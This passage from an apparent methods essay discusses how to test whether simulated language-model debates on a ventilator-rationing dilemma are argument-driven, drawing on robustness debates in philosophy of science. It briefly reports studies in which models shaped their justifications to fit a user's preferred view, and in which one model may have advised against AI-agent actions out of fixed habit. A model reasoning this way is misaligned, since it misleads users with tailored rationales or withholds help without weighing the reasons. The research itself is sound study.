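The stable and responsive panel supports the claim that the content of the ruling largely determined the verdict. Reversing the order moves rule 2's share by 2 or 3 points, while changing the ruling moves it by 55 or 60. The claim covers this argument, this dilemma and the base models tested.

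The stable and unresponsive panel supports only the claim that this system returns rule 2. That result might come from the base model's leaning, the wording of the four rules or the strictness of the personas. A researcher should also try other relevant changes before calling a panel unresponsive, because a persona with an absolute objection to withdrawal has good reason to ignore a court that permits it.

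For the unstable and responsive panel, the arguments and the speaking order both affect the verdict, by similar amounts. Anyone making a claim about the verdict therefore has to specify the speaking order. Panels close to an even split often behave like this because a small shift in either direction can change the winner, so instability is not evidence that the arguments have no effect.

The unstable and unresponsive panel supports no claim about moral arguments. Schupbach (2018) includes a comparable case from biology in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome, but it appeared only when researchers prepared the samples in certain ways, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created it.

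Tennant and colleagues' definition of moral robustness requires a model both to ignore distractions and to revise its advice when the facts change. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally go, but not if they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency.

It can be hard to tell whether arguments drive a model's answers. In the experiments by Tennant and colleagues, the user's stated preference had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which looks like independent judgment. But in the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's advice also hardly changed when the user gave it a new reason to act. This could reflect well-founded caution about such actions or a fixed habit of advising against them.

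Good reasons in the transcript don't show that an outcome was argument-driven, because a model may be able to defend the opposite verdict equally well. Tennant and colleagues found that once a user had stated a preferred view, models used more language justifying it, especially in the next reply, so the reasons had adapted to the conclusion the user wanted.

### When the arguments confirm what the model already favored

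Suppose the agents choose rule 2 in 90 percent of runs without debate and in 95 percent after hearing good arguments for it. When they hear the best case for rule 1 instead, they choose rule 2 in only 40 percent. These agents respond to arguments, but in most runs they would have chosen rule 2 without hearing any.

The panel would probably have decided differently if the arguments had pointed the other way, so its leaning did not make the debate pointless. But in most runs, the arguments the agents heard did not produce the verdict. Similarly, a judge may arrive inclined to acquit, hear a sound defence and acquit. We would not call her closed-minded if a strong prosecution could have changed her mind, but we would not credit the defence with winning her over either. An accurate report would say that the panel was open to argument and that the arguments strengthened a verdict it already favored.

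A high baseline also makes an argument's effect look smaller. Going from 90 to 95 percent for rule 2 multiplies its odds by 2.1, from 9 to 19. The same factor would take an evenly divided panel to 68 percent. The researcher can therefore give the same speeches to a base model with no clear leaning, or one that leans towards rule 1, and see whether its answers change.

The model's leaning may rest on good arguments. Its training text probably included many discussions of how to ration ventilators, and a person who already knew those discussions would not change their mind much on hearing them again. The leaning could just as well come from a tendency to favor compromise. A debate does not show which is the source, so the leaning should not be credited to the debate.

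### What philosophers of science mean by robustness

Philosophers of science have long debated whether agreement among different models supports a result. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that because every model contains artificial assumptions, a biologist cannot tell whether a result depends on the model's essentials or on its simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify different things. He summarized this approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called a result on which the models agree a "robust theorem".

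Levins gave an example of success and one of failure. Three quite different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Two models also agreed that a high rate of growth leads to a smaller average population, but here the agreement was misleading. In both, a high growth rate also made a population fall faster whenever it exceeded the number its environment could support. The result can be reversed by adding outside predators to the simpler model:

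d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K* − *px*

Here *x* is the population, *r* its growth rate, *K* the number the environment can support and *p* the rate of loss to predators. The population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

In a simulated debate, the specifications take the place of Levins's models, with speaking order and persona wording as their artificial details. A stable verdict may come from the moral argument the specifications share, as the researcher hopes, or from the base model they usually also share. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins did not offer robustness as a guarantee of truth.

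In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) extended the idea to measurements, experiments and perception, and explained why independence matters. If *m* independent methods each have a probability *p*₀ of error, they all fail with probability *p*₀ᵐ. Three methods that each fail 20 percent of the time all fail in 0.8 percent of cases. Suppose three panels have the same independent error rates, but for a set of debates there is also a 10 percent chance that their shared base model misleads every panel. The probability that all three are wrong is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7 percent, and adding more panels on that base model cannot bring it below 10 percent.

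Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for agreement that comes from a hidden common source. His main case was group selection, the idea that evolution also works through the success or failure of whole groups. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models, and almost all implied that group selection rarely matters. Michael Wade then found a strong effect in experiments with flour beetles. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model contained at least three of the five assumptions, and five models contained all of them.

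The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their opposing opinions did not make their models independent. Similarly, a simulated deontologist and consequentialist that run on the same base model are not independent just because they disagree.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, since he requires them to share a biological assumption. As Schupbach recounts, they also rejected the idea that the models need only be logically independent. A model with random mating contradicts one in which similar individuals mate, so if one is true, the other is false. Debates face the same difficulty because every specification contains the same dilemma and much the same arguments, so a win for rule 2 in one makes a win in the others more likely.

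Orzack and Sober also objected that agreement among models is not an observation of nature. That objection has less force against a claim about the simulation. Each rerun is an experiment on the simulated panel and provides evidence about what changes the panel's verdict, though it is not an observation of a human triage committee.

Michael Weisberg (2006), quoted in Harris's *Epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), said that robustness analysis finds robust results but does not confirm them. In his view, confirmation comes from separate evidence that the modelling framework suits the phenomenon, a notion Harris considers unclear. For simulated debates, such evidence would have to come from tests of whether language models respond sensibly to moral considerations in cases where people agree about the right response.

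The theorems in this literature also specify a cause, which a survival rate such as "Rule 2 wins in 90 percent of runs" does not. A standard example, the Volterra Principle, holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey will increase the prey and reduce the predators, other things being equal. A comparable claim for the ventilator case would be that more agents vote for rule 2 if they read that a court forbids withdrawal, other things being equal.

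Philosophers still disagree about how much robustness proves. Kuorikoski and colleagues argued that agreement among economic models guards against error by showing that a result does not depend on one particular false assumption. Harris replied that their argument needs an implausible kind of independence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this and accepts that agreement among models is not enough to establish a truth, but maintains that testing for robustness has other benefits. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) point out that finding fragility can be as useful as finding robustness, or more so. In a debate study, one arbitrary change that reliably reverses the verdict may be more informative than a hundred more reruns that agree.

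### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's account fits debates best because it does not require the tests to be independent. He argues that a new test adds support if it can eliminate a rival explanation that earlier tests could not. His example is Robert Brown, the botanist who in 1827 saw pollen grains jittering in water. Brown repeated the observation with pollen from other plants, which ruled out a peculiarity of the first species as the cause. He then used powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were too similar to pass a strict test of independence, but each one added support by eliminating a rival explanation.

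The motion did depend on the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. This fits the explanation later physicists accepted, that moving molecules push the particles about. A good explanation predicts where a result should change as well as where it should stay the same.

A test discriminates in Schupbach's sense only if its result is likely when the favored explanation is true and unlikely when the rival is true. Rewording the personas can show that the verdict does not depend on one wording, but the tenth rewording rules out almost no additional rival explanations. A more useful test is to find a base model that prefers rule 1 when it answers alone and see whether it switches to rule 2 after the debate.

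The table shows the difference with invented numbers. Suppose the verdict remains rule 2 under every rewording. The probability of that result is 0.9 if the arguments drive the verdict, 0.9 if the base model's leaning does, and 0.4 if something else does. Suppose a base model that leans towards rule 1 then also switches to rule 2. The probabilities of this second result under the same three explanations are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.5.

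| Explanation | At the start | After the rewordings | After the base model switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments | 30% | 34% | 80% |
| The base model's leaning | 50% | 56% | 7% |
| Something else | 20% | 10% | 13% |

The rewordings don't change the relative probability of the two main explanations, because both predicted the result equally well. The single test with a different base model does distinguish between them. However, the agents might still have followed the number of votes for rule 2 rather than the reasons, and the researcher needs the control with positions but no reasons to rule that out.

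In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward treats one thing as a cause of another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Editing the court ruling while keeping the speaker, the vote and the length of the speech the same comes close to this. Woodward also asks over what range of conditions a causal relationship holds, which he calls its invariance.

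On this view, the effect of the argument matters more than the verdict. Suppose rule 2 wins 80 percent of runs when the ruling forbids withdrawal and 45 percent when it permits it. With the speaking order reversed, the figures are 45 and 10 percent. A researcher could claim that a ruling that forbids withdrawal raises support for rule 2 by about 35 points under both orders, but not that the panel reliably picks rule 2, since reversing the order can change the majority verdict.

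### Candidate standards

As of October 2026, no standard for calling a simulated moral debate argument-driven seems to be generally accepted. The table applies five candidate standards to three invented panels. The stubborn panel picks rule 2 in 95 percent of runs, whatever anyone argues. The coin-tossing panel picks rule 1 or rule 2 at random. The argument-following panel picks rule 2 in 90 percent of runs under every arbitrary setting, but in only 30 percent when the court ruling permits withdrawal.

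| Standard | Stubborn panel | Coin-tossing panel | Argument-following panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of at least 80% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Flip rate no higher than the noise floor | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Clear majority in the worst specification | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Agreement across base models | Passes if they share its leaning | Usually fails | Passes if they follow the same arguments |
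| Stable and responsive | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A fixed percentage threshold is easy to register in advance and to compare between studies. But choosing 80 percent over 70 or 90 is arbitrary, and the same figure means different things with two options and with four. The percentage a study finds also depends on which specifications the researcher included.

Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but an erratic panel can pass this test. Two runs of the coin-tossing panel disagree half the time whether or not a setting has changed, so its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor.

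A small study can also appear to show invariance because it is too imprecise to detect an effect. The researcher should state how many extra flips would be tolerable and show that the true number is lower. If repeats disagree 18 percent of the time and altered pairs 20 percent, the researcher needs more than 900 pairs of runs in each condition to show with 95 percent confidence that the true difference is below 5 percentage points.

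Requiring a majority in the worst specification exposes any reversal, but it penalises researchers for testing more specifications. Suppose the verdict has a true survival rate of 90 percent in every specification, and each specification gets ten runs. The chance that at least one specification shows no majority for the verdict is about 1 percent with 8 specifications and 45 percent with 360. Fresh runs of the worst specifications reduce this problem, but one badly built specification can still decide the result.

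Agreement across separately trained base models addresses the most obvious common cause, a leaning in a single model. Ye and colleagues stress that robustness in one model does not establish a scientific claim. But models from different companies can still share a leaning, just as the twelve models of group selection shared assumptions. Disagreement is hard to interpret if one of the models is too weak to follow the debate. Models that start with different leanings provide a better test than models that only come from different companies.

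The two-part test is the only candidate that rejects the stubborn panel for the right reason. Its main difficulty is that deciding which changes in the arguments are relevant is partly a moral judgment. An extra life saved should move a consequentialist but perhaps not a strict deontologist. The test also needs thresholds for both parts and edited speeches of matching length, and it can give the wrong result for a panel that already leans strongly.

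Two recent proposals come close to it. Tennant and colleagues test for both properties, but only in single models. The audit card by Ye and colleagues has a "Robust" outcome, but a panel can receive it without responding to any argument unless the researcher's claim explicitly requires such a response.

For the ventilator case, a researcher could register a criterion with these conditions:

- Rule 2 wins most runs under each option of every arbitrary setting, averaged over the other settings.
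- Under each speaking order, replacing the ruling that forbids withdrawal with one that permits it lowers rule 2's share by at least 20 points more than a neutral edit of the same length.
- The ruling has a similar effect on at least one base model that does not favor rule 2 beforehand.

The 20-point figure is a judgement. A smaller effect could decide a close vote, and it may be reasonable to require a larger one before relying on the result. If only the first condition holds, the researcher can call the verdict stable. If only the second holds, they can say that the argument influenced the vote. They should call the outcome argument-driven only if all three conditions hold.

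### Good reasons for a verdict to change

Speaking order may not be arbitrary, because it can matter for good reasons. A later speaker can answer objections that an earlier speaker could not foresee, so reversing the order changes what the agents say as well as when they say it. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that reverses its moral advice when the considerations swap places to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. But they acknowledge that a user who raises a point late in a conversation may be trying to persuade the model, in which case the order carries some information.

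A researcher can test which explanation applies by saving the opening speeches from finished debates and showing them to new agents in different orders, with a note that the speakers wrote them independently. If the verdict still changes with the order, the order itself affects it. If it doesn't, the original difference probably came from what later speakers wrote in reply. That would be compatible with an argument-driven outcome, although the verdict would still depend on who had the chance to reply.

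Panels with different values should disagree, so the demand for stability does not apply to changes in the panel's moral views. A verdict that stays the same under every change of values needs a closer look, because it may be a solution that many moral views can accept, or the personas may have no effect on the base model. The private first ballots help to distinguish these possibilities. If the personas vote differently before the debate and agree afterwards, they at least started from different positions.

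People show order effects too, including those trained in moral reasoning. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects were no smaller when participants had to pause and consider other versions of the case, or among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue.

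Whether order effects in people excuse those in a simulated panel depends on the claim. If the aim is to imitate human judgment, a panel with no order effects might be unrealistic. If the claim is that the arguments determined the verdict, the human results are no defence, because a human committee whose decision depended on the order would fail the same test. The sizes of the human and simulated effects are also not directly comparable, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of whole scenarios, whereas a debate study changes the order of speakers on a single dilemma. A fair comparison would show people and agents the same speeches in the same orders.

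### Why argument-driven does not mean correct

A panel's verdict can be fully argument-driven and still be wrong. In the test with the invented ruling, a panel that follows the arguments changes its verdict because of a court decision that does not exist outside the fiction. Panels can also follow invalid reasoning, or accept a sound argument while missing a stronger one that no speaker raised.

Conversely, the panel that never changes its verdict may be right. If withdrawing a ventilator for another patient's sake is wrong, a base model that always rejects it gives the correct verdict without responding to any argument. The tests described here cannot detect whether a verdict is correct. Tennant and colleagues designed their analysis to be neutral about values, so it measures whether a model's judgments are consistent, not whether they are right.

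When critics know that an outcome is argument-driven, they can check whether the premise that moved the votes is true and ask what the panel would have decided if somebody had answered it. The transcript gives them no such starting point when the verdict comes from the base model's leaning, because refuting the stated reasons would not have changed the result.
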